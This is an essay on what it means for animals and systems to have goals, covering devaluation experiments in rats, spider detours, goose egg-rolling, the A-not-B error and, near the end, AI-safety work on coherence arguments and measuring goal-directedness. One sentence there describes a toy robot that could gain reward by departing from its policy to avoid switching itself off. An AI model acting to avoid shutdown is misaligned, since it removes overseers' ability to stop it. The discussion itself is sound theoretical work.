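A hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. Soon the rat is pressing many times a minute. It may be pressing because it wants the pellet and has learned that pressing produces one. Or the pellets may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Psychologists call this second kind of pressing a habit, and it doesn't require the rat to represent the food.

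Both explanations predict that a rewarded rat will press more, as the philosopher Stephen Butterfill points out in a lecture, *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, so watching the rat won't reveal which is right. Researchers could disturb a tadpole's development but not change how much a normal face was worth to it, whereas they can change how much a pellet is worth to a rat.

### The devaluation test

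Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with it, which had three main steps:

1. **Training.** Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food. They also received another food for free, whatever they did. One food was sugar pellets and the other was grain pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** With the lever gone, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For the experimental group this was the food they had pressed for. For the control group it was the free food.
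3. **Test.** The lever came back, but pressing it delivered nothing.

The lever had to be absent during devaluation because a rat that fell ill soon after pressing might learn to avoid the lever itself. The free food made the comparison fair because every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a food it used to eat. The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced that food.

The rats had to be tested without food because otherwise even a rat acting purely from habit would press, receive a pellet that now disgusted it, and stop. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, notes that pressing can fall for this reason even when the rat did not expect the food.

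The experimental rats pressed less than the control rats. Adams and Dickinson then let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. The experimental rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced a certain food and that this food was now bad. Something inside them must therefore have stood for that food in particular and affected how much they pressed. This is much better evidence for a representation of an outcome than anything researchers have found in bacteria or flatworms.

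### Two learners with the same score

Suppose that a pellet is worth 20 to a rat and that half of all presses produce one. Imagine two simple learners in the rat's position. One, the storer, keeps a single number for how well pressing has paid on average, which is 10. The other, the calculator, remembers the chance of food and the value of food separately, and multiplies them whenever it has to decide:

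0.5 × 20 = 10.

Both give pressing a score of 10, so they press equally often. Then the food's value falls to 0. The calculator works out 0.5 × 0 = 0 and stops pressing, while the storer still has its score of 10 and keeps pressing. In computer science, the calculator's method is called model-based, because it uses a model of what each action leads to.

The storer is not stupid, and it can learn from new results. Suppose that each press moves its number a fifth of the way toward what the press has just earned. After one press that produces a worthless pellet, the number falls to

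10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8,

and after another it falls to 6.4. If the test delivered food, the storer would soon stop pressing as well. Withholding the food doesn't keep its number from falling, since a press that produces nothing also earns 0. But the number then falls equally fast whichever food the experimenters have spoiled. Only the calculator presses less in the experimental group than in the control group.

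Real rats fall between the two. Adams and Dickinson's experimental rats pressed less but did not stop. Butterfill presents this as a puzzle, because the pressing should not have fallen if it was a habit, and should have stopped if the rats were acting on the value of the food. He proposes that both processes can contribute to the same action. Dickinson had also suspected that the remaining pressing was habitual.

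### How a rat acquires a habit

In 1982 Adams varied how much training rats received before the test. Nelson describes the results:

| Training | Did spoiling the food reduce pressing in the test? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one for every press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one for every press | No |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, most of them over 2 days | Yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, most of them over 10 days | No |
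| 100 earned rewards and several hundred free ones | No |

When the food came back, the rats that had received 500 rewards and had an aversion to it pressed less. So the aversion had worked, even though these rats had kept pressing while the food was absent.

The table doesn't quite support the conclusion that repetition turns actions into habits. Rats that had pressed about 500 times still acted on the food's value if the training was quick. Giving rats extra food they hadn't earned was enough to make their pressing insensitive to the food's value.

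The way the lever pays also matters. All the earliest devaluation experiments failed, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, and all of them had used an interval schedule, on which a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of paying. If a rat presses B times a minute and each press has a chance n of producing a pellet, a ratio schedule gives it

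Y = nB

pellets a minute. With n at 0.1, 10 presses a minute earn one pellet and 20 presses earn two. For an interval schedule, a common formula is

Y = B / (tB + a),

where t is the average wait for a new pellet and a depends on how the rat spaces its presses. If t and a are both 1, then 10 presses a minute earn 0.91 pellets and 20 presses earn 0.95. A rat that doubles its effort gains about one extra pellet every 23 minutes.

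Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules in 1983, matching the chance that a press would produce food in one comparison and how often food arrived in another. Both times, devaluing the food reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

Dickinson's explanation is that a rat learns what its pressing does by experiencing that more pressing brings more food. A rat on an interval schedule rarely has that experience. A highly practised rat may not have it either, because it presses so steadily that it never finds out what happens when it stops. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on the training.

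Choice seems to prevent habits from forming. Perez and Dickinson describe rats that chose between two levers, each delivering a different food on an interval schedule. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when the test offered them only one lever, but rats that had trained with a single lever did not. Butterfill describes a similar result in three- and four-year-olds in another lecture, *Training Effects*. The children performed actions to see video clips, then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Those who had trained with both actions available then mostly chose the action that showed the other clip, while those who had trained with one action at a time chose the two equally often.

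Some rats never seem to form the habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food only while a tone played. Even after as many as 66 sessions on an interval schedule, they pressed the lever less once the food had made them ill.

Whether a rat acts on the value of its food depends on its history as well as its species. Two rats can press the same lever at the same rate even if only one is acting on the pellet's value.

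### Dickinson's two criteria

Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action in 2001, and Okasha discusses both. The goal criterion, which devaluation tests, requires an action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The instrumental criterion requires the action to be sensitive to the causal link between action and outcome.

The instrumental criterion is needed because a rat could pass the devaluation test without knowing what pressing does. If the lever is always there when food arrives, the rat may come to find the lever attractive and paw at it. Spoiling the food would then make the lever less attractive, and the rat would press it less.

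A contingency test rules this out by changing what pressing does without changing the food's value. In one version, food arrives by itself and pressing delays it. A rat that knows what pressing does should stop, but one merely drawn to the lever should keep pressing.

The storer from the earlier example would also stop eventually, since presses that earn nothing lower the number it stores. A 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. Rats had two levers, both of which kept earning pellets throughout the test. Sugar solution now also arrived for free, about every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both at similar rates.

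Both levers still delivered pellets, so the pellets cannot explain why the less practised rats preferred the other lever. But a system that only stored a value for each action might also learn this preference if it credited each press with everything that soon followed. The contingency test therefore supports the claim that rats understand causes less strongly than the devaluation test supports the claim that they represent their food.

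Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too demanding, an objection he credits to Carruthers and to Allen and Bekoff. An animal may need to reason along the lines of "if I did this, I would get that" to learn that its food now depends on a different action. Acting on something like a belief and a desire seems to require less.

An experiment with chicks supports the objection. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an alley with a food bowl that moved away at twice their speed when they ran toward it and came closer when they ran away. The chicks kept running toward the bowl. They fail the contingency test, yet they were very probably trying to reach the food.

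The criterion is right that something in the rat has to connect pressing with food, because wanting food can't by itself explain why the rat presses a lever instead of washing its face. But that connection could be inherited and fixed, or it could be about where the food is rather than what the action does. For example, a chick that can only run toward food has a connection between running and food that works almost everywhere outside Hershberger's alley.

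If that is right, the ability to learn a new causal link is good evidence that an animal is pursuing a goal, but an animal can pursue a goal without that ability. Okasha suggests calling behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that explaining it feasibly requires beliefs and desires. He admits that this criterion is vague. It also makes whether a behaviour counts as goal-directed depend on how good researchers are at thinking of simpler explanations.

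### Working for food that has gone bad

The calculator always has an up-to-date value for food, but rats apparently do not. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. When they could next press the lever, they pressed it as much as rats that had fallen ill hours after drinking. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime.

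The illness had evidently changed how the sugar would taste, but the rats had to taste it to find that out. Until then they were working for a drink they would no longer like. A representation has to be capable of being wrong, and the rats' estimate of the sugar's value seems to have been wrong because it stayed high after the illness.

In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla found instead that rats pressed less after a single illness, even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food, so they taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Rats that received the injection straight after drinking sugar performed the final action less often than rats that received it six hours later, but the two groups did not differ on the earlier action. In another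 experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action and had no effect on the final one.

Two actions toward the same drink can depend on different information about it. Balleine and colleagues think a simpler process, in which signals of food directly affect behaviour, influences the action nearest the food. This makes it harder to describe the rat as having one goal, with one value, that controls everything it does to get the drink.

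These experiments also show that representing an outcome does not make it a goal. A rat with an aversion to sugar pellets isn't trying to get them, but it still represents them, since otherwise the aversion could not reduce its pressing.

### The trouble with finding habits in people

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training and failed each time, though this should be easy if long practice turns actions into habits. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, some with 6 training trials and others with 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal that had protected it. Extra training did not produce stronger habits.

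Two of the five experiments were attempts to repeat the only study that had succeeded. In that study, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack more than people with one day. Two later teams, one led by Pool and the other by Gera, also found no effect of the extra training. But most people in both groups kept responding for the snack they had just eaten, and the teams concluded that one day had been enough to create a habit.

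Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest more simply that these people may still have wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it right away, so they could save it for later, or they might have pressed because they were bored. To test this, the researchers used money instead of food, and made one of the outcomes cost money after training. They tested 107 students and found no difference between one and three days of training. Most students adjusted to the new value. Habit-like responses were more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked less well and those who had misunderstood the instructions. A new analysis of the data from Pool's and Gera's teams also linked apparent habits to weak devaluation.

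Passing the devaluation test is therefore more informative than failing it. A person or a rat can pass only if something represents the outcome, but a person may fail because of a habit, a lingering appetite or a misunderstanding. Even when the devaluation works, a failure does not show that a habit is unusually strong. For example, de Wit and colleagues suggest that people with compulsive disorders may fail such tests because their goal-directed control is weak. The evidence for habits is better in rats than in people, because experimenters can check afterwards that the overtrained rats dislike the food.

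*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) suggests that contingency tests do not solve the problem. Time pressure may work better. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which the same people responded out of habit when they had to answer very quickly, but acted on the current value of the outcome when they had longer. That is decent evidence for two kinds of control in one person. Another approach is to look for positive signs of a habit instead of inferring one from a failure to adjust. *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study of rats with two levers, reports presses that were tied to particular signals and insensitive to devaluation.

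Hommel doubts the division between goal-directed action and habit. On his theory, every action is a compromise among several criteria, so someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may be satisfying a different criterion, such as doing what the experimenter seems to expect. If he is right, psychologists may have to give up the idea of a separate habit system, but they could still conclude that a rat that passes the devaluation test represents its food.

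### Does a Portia spider know where it is going?

*Portia* spiders hunt other spiders, and they often have to lose sight of their prey to get round an obstacle. Okasha describes a simple rule in which the horizontal lines in view determine which way the spider moves. This seems to show that the spider needs no representation of where it is going, but later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion.

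In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower and could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. Water surrounded the platform below, and the only dry routes to the boxes were two roundabout walkways. Once a spider had climbed down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

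A rule about lines might still explain how a spider picks a route from the top of the tower. But the spider then has to retain something about its choice on the way down, because the prey is no longer there to guide it.

In a 2017 experiment by Cross and Jackson, a *Portia* saw a number of prey, took a detour that hid them from view, and then saw the scene again. In some trials the experimenters changed the number of prey during the detour. The spiders behaved differently when one had become two, for example, but not when three had become six. This suggests that they retained some information about the prey, not just a direction to walk in, and that the experimenters had made that information false.

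These experiments are evidence that spiders represent their prey, but they do not test whether a spider acts on what the prey is worth. To test that, an experimenter would have to make one kind of prey unattractive outside the detour task, then see whether spiders still took the detour to reach it.

The debate about *Portia* has focused on how the spider finds its prey, and has hardly questioned that it is pursuing prey. Okasha denies that the spider plans but still describes it as hunting. If people can change their minds about the representation and still think the spider has the same goal, then the ordinary concept of a goal probably does not require a representation.

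### Which goals need a representation

Psychologists use "goal-directed" in a narrow sense that, more or less by definition, requires a representation of the outcome. The devaluation test helps to show which actions qualify, but it cannot show that a system must represent a goal to have one in the wider sense.

The overtrained rat presses a lever that used to produce pellets it would now refuse, so it seems wrong to say that it presses in order to get them. The pellets explain how it came to press the lever, much as natural selection explains why a frog strikes at flies. But the rat may still be aiming to get the lever down, because if someone moved the lever a little to the left, the rat would presumably reach further left.

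*E. coli* would do badly on a devaluation test. It swims toward MeAsp, which it cannot feed on, and nothing in its known mechanism would let it learn that doing so brings no food. This suggests that the bacterium does not act on a representation of what it will gain. But it is evidence that the bacterium has no goal only if we already assume that goals require such a representation, which is the claim in dispute.

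Representation seems necessary to pursue an outcome for its current value. An animal that does this can give up a goal as soon as it learns that the outcome has gone bad, while one that has only stored a value for pressing has to keep pressing until it experiences the worse outcome.

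## A goose rolling a missing egg and an infant searching in the wrong place: persistence and stopping

When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks her beak over the egg and slowly rolls it back in. Eggs do not roll straight, so she moves her beak from side to side to stop it slipping away. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen analysed this movement in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes how, if someone takes the egg away while she is rolling it, the goose continues the movement all the way to the nest and goes through the motion of tucking the egg under her.

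In the standard account of the experiment, the pull toward the nest continues, but the side-to-side movements stop because there is no longer an egg to wobble. Lorenz and Tinbergen called the side-to-side movements a taxis, a movement that an outside stimulus guides from moment to moment. They considered the pull an instinctive pattern, which the sight of an egg sets off but does not guide.

The goose is a problem for anyone who treats persistence as a sign of having a goal. Once the egg was gone, the sideways movements that had corrected for its motion stopped, but the pull continued because it didn't depend on feedback from the egg.

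*Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, offers a rival reading, in which the goose is controlling the pressure of the egg against the back of her bill. The visitor uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until the program disconnects the mouse. For some time afterwards, both the visitor and a simulated feedback system go on making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target. So a movement that briefly outlasts its object may still have been under control. The goose, however, finishes the whole movement. Measuring her speed could test the two readings, since she should pull faster once the egg has gone if she is trying to restore lost pressure, but keep the same pace if she is running through a fixed movement.

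Some animals perform a whole hunt when there is no prey. Lorenz (1978), in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, recalls a starling he watched as a schoolboy. It stared up at a white ceiling as though insects were flying there, took off, snapped at the air, returned to its perch, made the movements of killing prey, swallowed and settled down. Lorenz took a long time to accept that the room contained no tiny insects. The starling stopped without having caught anything, whereas Mayr held that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint.

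Lorenz did not think it absurd that the starling might be hallucinating an insect, because the same thing surely happens in its nervous system whether or not there is prey. If he was right, the starling stopped because it represented a success that had not occurred. But the movements are weak evidence for this, since a golfer can practise her swing without a ball and without imagining one.

### One pull or a whole retrieval

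Geese do respond to failure over a longer period. If the egg rolls away, the goose settles back on the nest, notices the egg still outside and starts again. *Egg retrieval by Blue Geese* (Prevett and Prevett, 1973) reports a test in which eggs were placed outside the nests of 42 females of a related species. All 42 rolled them back, some through thick clumps of dwarf birch. One goose failed 13 times in ten minutes to get her egg over a 12-centimetre rise at the edge of the nest. The next day the egg was inside, though nobody saw how it got there. Distance mattered more than obstacles. Three of five eggs placed 90 to 95 centimetres away had not moved a day later, but the geese quickly retrieved them from 60 centimetres.

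Whether the goose persists therefore depends on whether we consider one pull or the whole retrieval, just as a frog's hunt can involve correction even if its strike does not. It also depends on her goal. When the experimenter takes the egg away, she has failed if she wants that particular egg in the nest, and should then look for it, but she has succeeded if she only wants no egg lying outside. To tell which goal she has, an experimenter could hide the egg behind a nearby tuft of grass and see whether she searches.

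### The wasp that supposedly never learns

A female *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. According to a story that Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, she will do this indefinitely. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine.

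Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times in the 1870s. But Fabre also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon saw through the trick and dragged their crickets straight in. Dennett and Hofstadter took the story from books that an engineer, Dean Wooldridge, published in the 1960s. Wooldridge's own probable source mentioned a wasp that broke out of the routine, and he left her out. Keijzer found that later tests also gave mixed results:

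| Observer | Wasp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times; some in another colony stopped after two or three |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, on three days, repeated it four to seven times |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four |
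| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noted that some wasps use it to turn round so they can pull the prey in backwards. Jane Brockmann thought repositioning the prey and going in again stops it from getting stuck in the tunnel.

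Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp is poor evidence that wasps lack goals. She was certainly persistent, fetching the cricket back every time he moved it. Keijzer quotes Millikan's conclusion that the wasp seems not to understand her purpose well enough to know when she has accomplished it. But the cricket is still outside when she repeats her visit to the burrow, so she has not yet accomplished her purpose, and her failure is that she doesn't leave out a step.

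A wasp that forgot each attempt as soon as it ended would behave the same way, because every displacement would seem to her like the first. Similarly, a man who could not form new memories might check the oven every time he reached his front door, but he would still be trying to leave the house safely. The forty repetitions suggest that this wasp did not learn from what had just happened, but a system can have a goal without learning how to reach it better.

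### The A-not-B error

Human infants make a similar mistake. An adult sits an infant of 8 to 12 months in front of two hiding places, A and B, such as boxes. The adult shows the infant a toy, hides it at A and lets the infant find it. After the infant has found it there at least three times, the adult hides the toy at B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A.

Barandiaran and Rama collect many of the findings on this error. It becomes more common with more searches at A and with a longer delay before the infant can reach, though they add that it disappears if the delay is too long. Older infants need longer delays to make the error, about three seconds at eight months and five at ten months. Infants often repeat it for five to seven trials, and it usually disappears at around 12 months. Researchers have found the same error in cats, dogs, horses, donkeys and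 mules.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who made the error famous, thought it showed that infants of this age have an immature idea of what an object is. In his view, they think of the toy as whatever their own action brings back, rather than as something that exists in a place regardless of what they do, so they repeat the action that brought it back before.

Esther Thelen and her colleagues proposed a different explanation, which does not require the infant to have a mistaken idea about objects. Each reach to A leaves a memory of the movement that makes another reach to A more likely. Seeing the toy go into B draws the infant toward B, but this influence fades during the delay. The infant reaches for whichever place has the stronger pull when the movement begins.

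To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each reach to A adds 1 to the pull of A, and seeing the toy hidden at B gives B a pull of 8, which halves every two seconds. After three reaches, A has a pull of 3. If the infant searches after two seconds, B still has a pull of 4, so the infant correctly reaches for B. After four seconds, B's pull is down to 2, so the infant reaches for A. With five earlier reaches to A, even a two-second delay produces the error. If B's pull halves only every four seconds in an older infant, the error after three reaches needs a longer delay. This simple version does not explain why very long delays should remove the error. Perhaps by then infants have lost interest, or search at random.

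Several results favour Thelen's explanation:

- Infants do better if they stand up for the B trials after sitting for the A trials. An idea about objects should not depend on posture, but a memory of a movement might.
- If an adult moves the infant to the other side of the table, so that B is now on the side where A was, the infant succeeds. The infant seems to repeat a movement to the left rather than a search at a particular place.
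- Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues found in 1999 that infants make the error even when there is no toy, and the adult only draws attention to one lid and then the other.

Piaget could explain the first two results, because he also tied the object to the infant's own actions. The experiment without a toy is much harder for him to explain, since an infant can't be mistaken about where a toy is if nobody has hidden one. He also doesn't predict that younger infants should do better. Barandiaran and Rama say that younger babies avoid the error only because they can't get to either box, but Clearfield and colleagues reported in 2006 that young infants reach correctly in A-not-B tasks. Thelen's account can explain this success if very young infants reach so unsteadily that they retain little memory of a movement to repeat.

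Infants do not reliably look in the wrong place, and some look at B while reaching for A, so something in the infant still registers where the toy went. The infant appears to have kept the goal of getting the toy but selected an action that doesn't achieve it. The reach to A counts as an error only because the infant is after the toy, since the same reach would succeed if the goal were to repeat the last movement.

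### Starting, correcting and finishing

Barandiaran and Rama use the A-not-B error to illustrate three requirements for behaviour with a purpose:

1. **Initiation.** The behaviour must begin, perhaps gradually, to take its shape from the goal. A woman who finds a 50-euro note on the pavement was not walking in order to find it, but she bends down in order to pick it up.
2. **Execution that can adjust.** She must be able to compensate for disturbances, such as a gust of wind, and to try another way if something blocks her path.
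3. **Termination that depends on the goal.** If she succeeds, she moves on to something else. If she fails, she either tries again or abandons the goal in a way that makes sense given her other goals.

Their example of the third requirement is a party guest who wants ginger ale. He tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café. If the café had none, he might give up on ginger ale and settle for iced tea, since he would still want a drink.

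Barandiaran and Rama use "persistence" for renewed effort after failure and "compensation" for returning to course after a disturbance. They recognise that renewed effort can be evidence for or against a goal. Someone who knocks on a door again may be trying to get an answer, but a shocked soldier who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty machine gun is no longer responding to what the gun does. They treat a person who compulsively checks a locked door as the same kind of case as the soldier. That comparison seems hasty, because she may be trying to feel certain that the door is locked, and checking may never give her that feeling.

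The goose begins her pull because she sees an egg, and her sideways movements compensate for its wobble. But the pull ends the same way whether or not she has an egg, so it fails the third requirement. The whole retrieval comes closer to meeting that requirement, since a goose whose egg rolls away tries again. Barandiaran and Rama allow the same behaviour to fall under different requirements at different scales, so they could count the retrieval as purposeful even if the final part of the pull doesn't respond to the egg's absence.

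The infant clearly meets the second requirement, because infants change course when experimenters move the target while they are on the way to it. The evidence on termination is weaker. Infants look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama also count errors on repeated trials as renewed effort, but the experimenter starts each new trial. What infants do in the seconds after they find A empty would be more informative. Barandiaran and Rama found almost no published record of this, although some experimenters told them privately that infants sometimes go straight from A to B. We know even less about giving up, because researchers usually exclude infants who become fussy or lose interest.

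### Giving up, forgetting and acting in a second

Actual persistence is not necessary for having a goal, because people often have goals without persisting. A man who phones a restaurant, finds the line engaged and makes a sandwich instead was trying to book a table. A woman who sets out to post a letter, meets a friend and forgets about it had the goal of posting it until they met. Someone who flicks a crumb off her sleeve also has a goal, but she finishes before anything can interrupt her.

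A weaker condition is that the system *would* have continued if something had disturbed it. This covers the crumb, because she would presumably have flicked it again if it had stuck to her sleeve. But it excludes the man with the sandwich, who did not continue. Making an exception for anyone who changes goals, as the cat waiting for a mouse would have done for salmon, does not solve this, because the man may still have wanted the table, but not enough to dial again.

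We could weaken the condition further and require only that he would have continued after some disturbance, however slight. He would probably have dialled again if his finger had slipped. Nearly everyone with a goal may meet this condition, but so does the marble, so it does little to explain what having a goal involves. Some acts also leave no time for correction. Someone who throws a coin into a well can't control it once she lets go, and if she had resolved to throw only once, she would not have tried again after a miss.

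Barandiaran and Rama's account handles the restaurant case better because it allows for abandonment. The man stopped phoning when he heard the engaged tone and found another way to get dinner. Forgetting is harder for the account to explain. The woman with the letter did not succeed, try again or decide to give up. They could reply that their requirements concern what an agent is ready to do at each moment of the action, and that until she met her friend she was ready to post the letter, look for another postbox or turn back if the post office was on strike. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on claims about what she would have done, which face the same problems as the counterfactual accounts of goals.

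Their account also explains why stopping can be better evidence of a goal than continuing. Suppose two people seem to be searching a flat for keys. One stops when she finds them, or when her husband calls to say he has them. The other opens the same drawers in the same order all afternoon, even with the keys in his hand. He is harder to stop, but we have much less reason to think he is looking for keys.

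### Keeping a goal

In the 1980s, the American philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what it takes to keep a goal over time. He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want to spend Friday in Paris and also want to spend it at home, but once she intends to take the morning train to Paris, she has settled the question. On Wednesday she works out how to get to the station rather than reconsidering whether to go, and she turns down an invitation to lunch at home on Friday.

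Bratman thought that intentions resist reconsideration, and that they should, because people have limited time to think and cannot weigh every option again whenever they act. People also need to coordinate. If the traveller might change her mind every morning, a friend in Paris could not rely on her to turn up, and she could not sensibly book a hotel.

A person can resist reconsidering a decision and still be able to reconsider it. If the railway workers go on strike, the traveller should think again, and a person who could not do so would be stubborn or ill. The traveller and the goose both carry on with what they have started, but the traveller does so because she has settled on a goal, and a good enough reason would change her mind. The goose completes the pull even after the egg has disappeared, which is about as good a reason to stop rolling as a goose could have.

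Goal retention is also independent of persistence. The student who dropped her course showed persistence without retention. A man may intend to learn Greek for twenty years and sit down with his textbook every winter, but never return to it on an evening when a phone call interrupts him. He has kept his goal far longer than the student kept hers, but is much worse at returning to it after an interruption.

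Retention is not necessary for having a goal, since the woman with the crumb had hers for only a second. Nor does every goal involve an intention of Bratman's kind. A hungry rat can act to get a pellet without having settled what it will do later. But retention lets a system pursue goals that take longer than a single stretch of behaviour, and have a goal while doing nothing about it. The traveller still intends to catch the train while she is asleep on Thursday night, even though she isn't moving toward Paris, correcting any error or choosing between actions.

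## A mouse choosing a path to cheese: reading goals from choices alone

An experimenter puts a mouse in the middle of a corridor and a piece of cheese at one end, on the left some days and on the right on others. The mouse goes to the cheese every time. A single left turn might come from habit or a preference for the dark, but neither would keep taking the mouse to the cheese after the cheese changed sides. Perhaps enough correct choices would prove that the mouse has the goal of getting the cheese. Or perhaps having a goal just means choosing correctly, in which case we would not need to know what happens inside the mouse.

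### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came close to the second view. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's makeup and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player who can't calculate what a computer's circuits will do next can still expect its chess program to take her queen if she leaves it undefended.

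Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. Okasha distinguishes what makes something goal-directed from how people can tell that it is, just as atomic number makes something gold while colour helps people recognise it. On Dennett's view, goal-directedness has no equivalent of the atomic number, because a system that can be predicted in this way needs no further property to have beliefs and desires.

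This gives Dennett an answer to the marble example. A few measurements and the laws of motion predict where a marble will stop in its bowl and every overshoot before then. Supposing that the marble wants to reach the bottom predicts only where it will stop, so it adds nothing.

### Shah's argument that every behaviour maximizes something

Predicting behaviour from a goal means little if every behaviour fits some goal. Decision theorists and computer scientists usually describe goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Some writers on AI have argued that a very intelligent system would have to pursue goals, because consistent choices always maximize some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that all choices maximize some utility function, not only consistent ones.

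His proof is short. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Take any policy that always picks a definite action, let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the highest possible value. So a robot that only twitches maximizes this function, although nobody would say it is trying to achieve anything.

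The proof needs a small change if the system's actions affect how long it keeps running. A robot whose policy is to twitch ten times and then switch itself off could collect more reward by departing from its policy once and staying on. Giving zero reward for every step after the first departure solves this.

If the twitching robot has no goal, then "goal-directed" cannot just mean "maximizes some utility function", and we have to restrict which utility functions count as goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed AI as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. But requiring a goal to concern outcomes rather than the actions themselves does not exclude the robot, because twitching has outcomes too. It might leave a pattern of scratches on the floor, and a utility function could give 1 to exactly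 that pattern and 0 to every other.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a better restriction, which is close to Dennett's idea. A system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximizer. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot as accurately as one that models the whole world and calculates which movements would produce those scratches. It is also shorter, so the robot is not goal-directed by this definition.

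The same post considers a version that depends on how a particular observer can best predict the system. Shah objected that many people without technical training best predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops have goals. Using the shortest program avoids this dependence on the observer's knowledge, but no general procedure can find that program, so the restriction is hard to apply.

### Five tests from the literature

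Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed what people had written about goal-directedness, mostly in AI safety, and drew out five tests for a definition:

- It should not let every utility function count as a goal.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal should help to predict its behaviour, compared with a description of its mechanism.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their surroundings change.
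- They should take account of consequences further in the future.
- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, though they need only a minimal ability to achieve them.

Shimi and his co-authors present these as common assumptions and do not endorse them all. The fourth looks wrong as a general test. It comes almost entirely from work on the dangers of AI, where long-term plans matter most, but someone who flicks a crumb off her sleeve is certainly trying to remove it, even though she is looking less than a second ahead. The fifth is also doubtful, because in the search for the hidden heat source, distance made the person less efficient but no less eager to find it.

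The second test is the one that Dennett's view most directly supports, and researchers have found a way to put a number on it.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts a choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better we can predict its choices if we suppose it has a certain goal. They illustrate the method with a mouse and some cheese, which is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right.

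They begin with a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which. The side the cheese is on influences which way the mouse goes, and both determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. They then propose that the mouse's movement is a decision and that the mouse's utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

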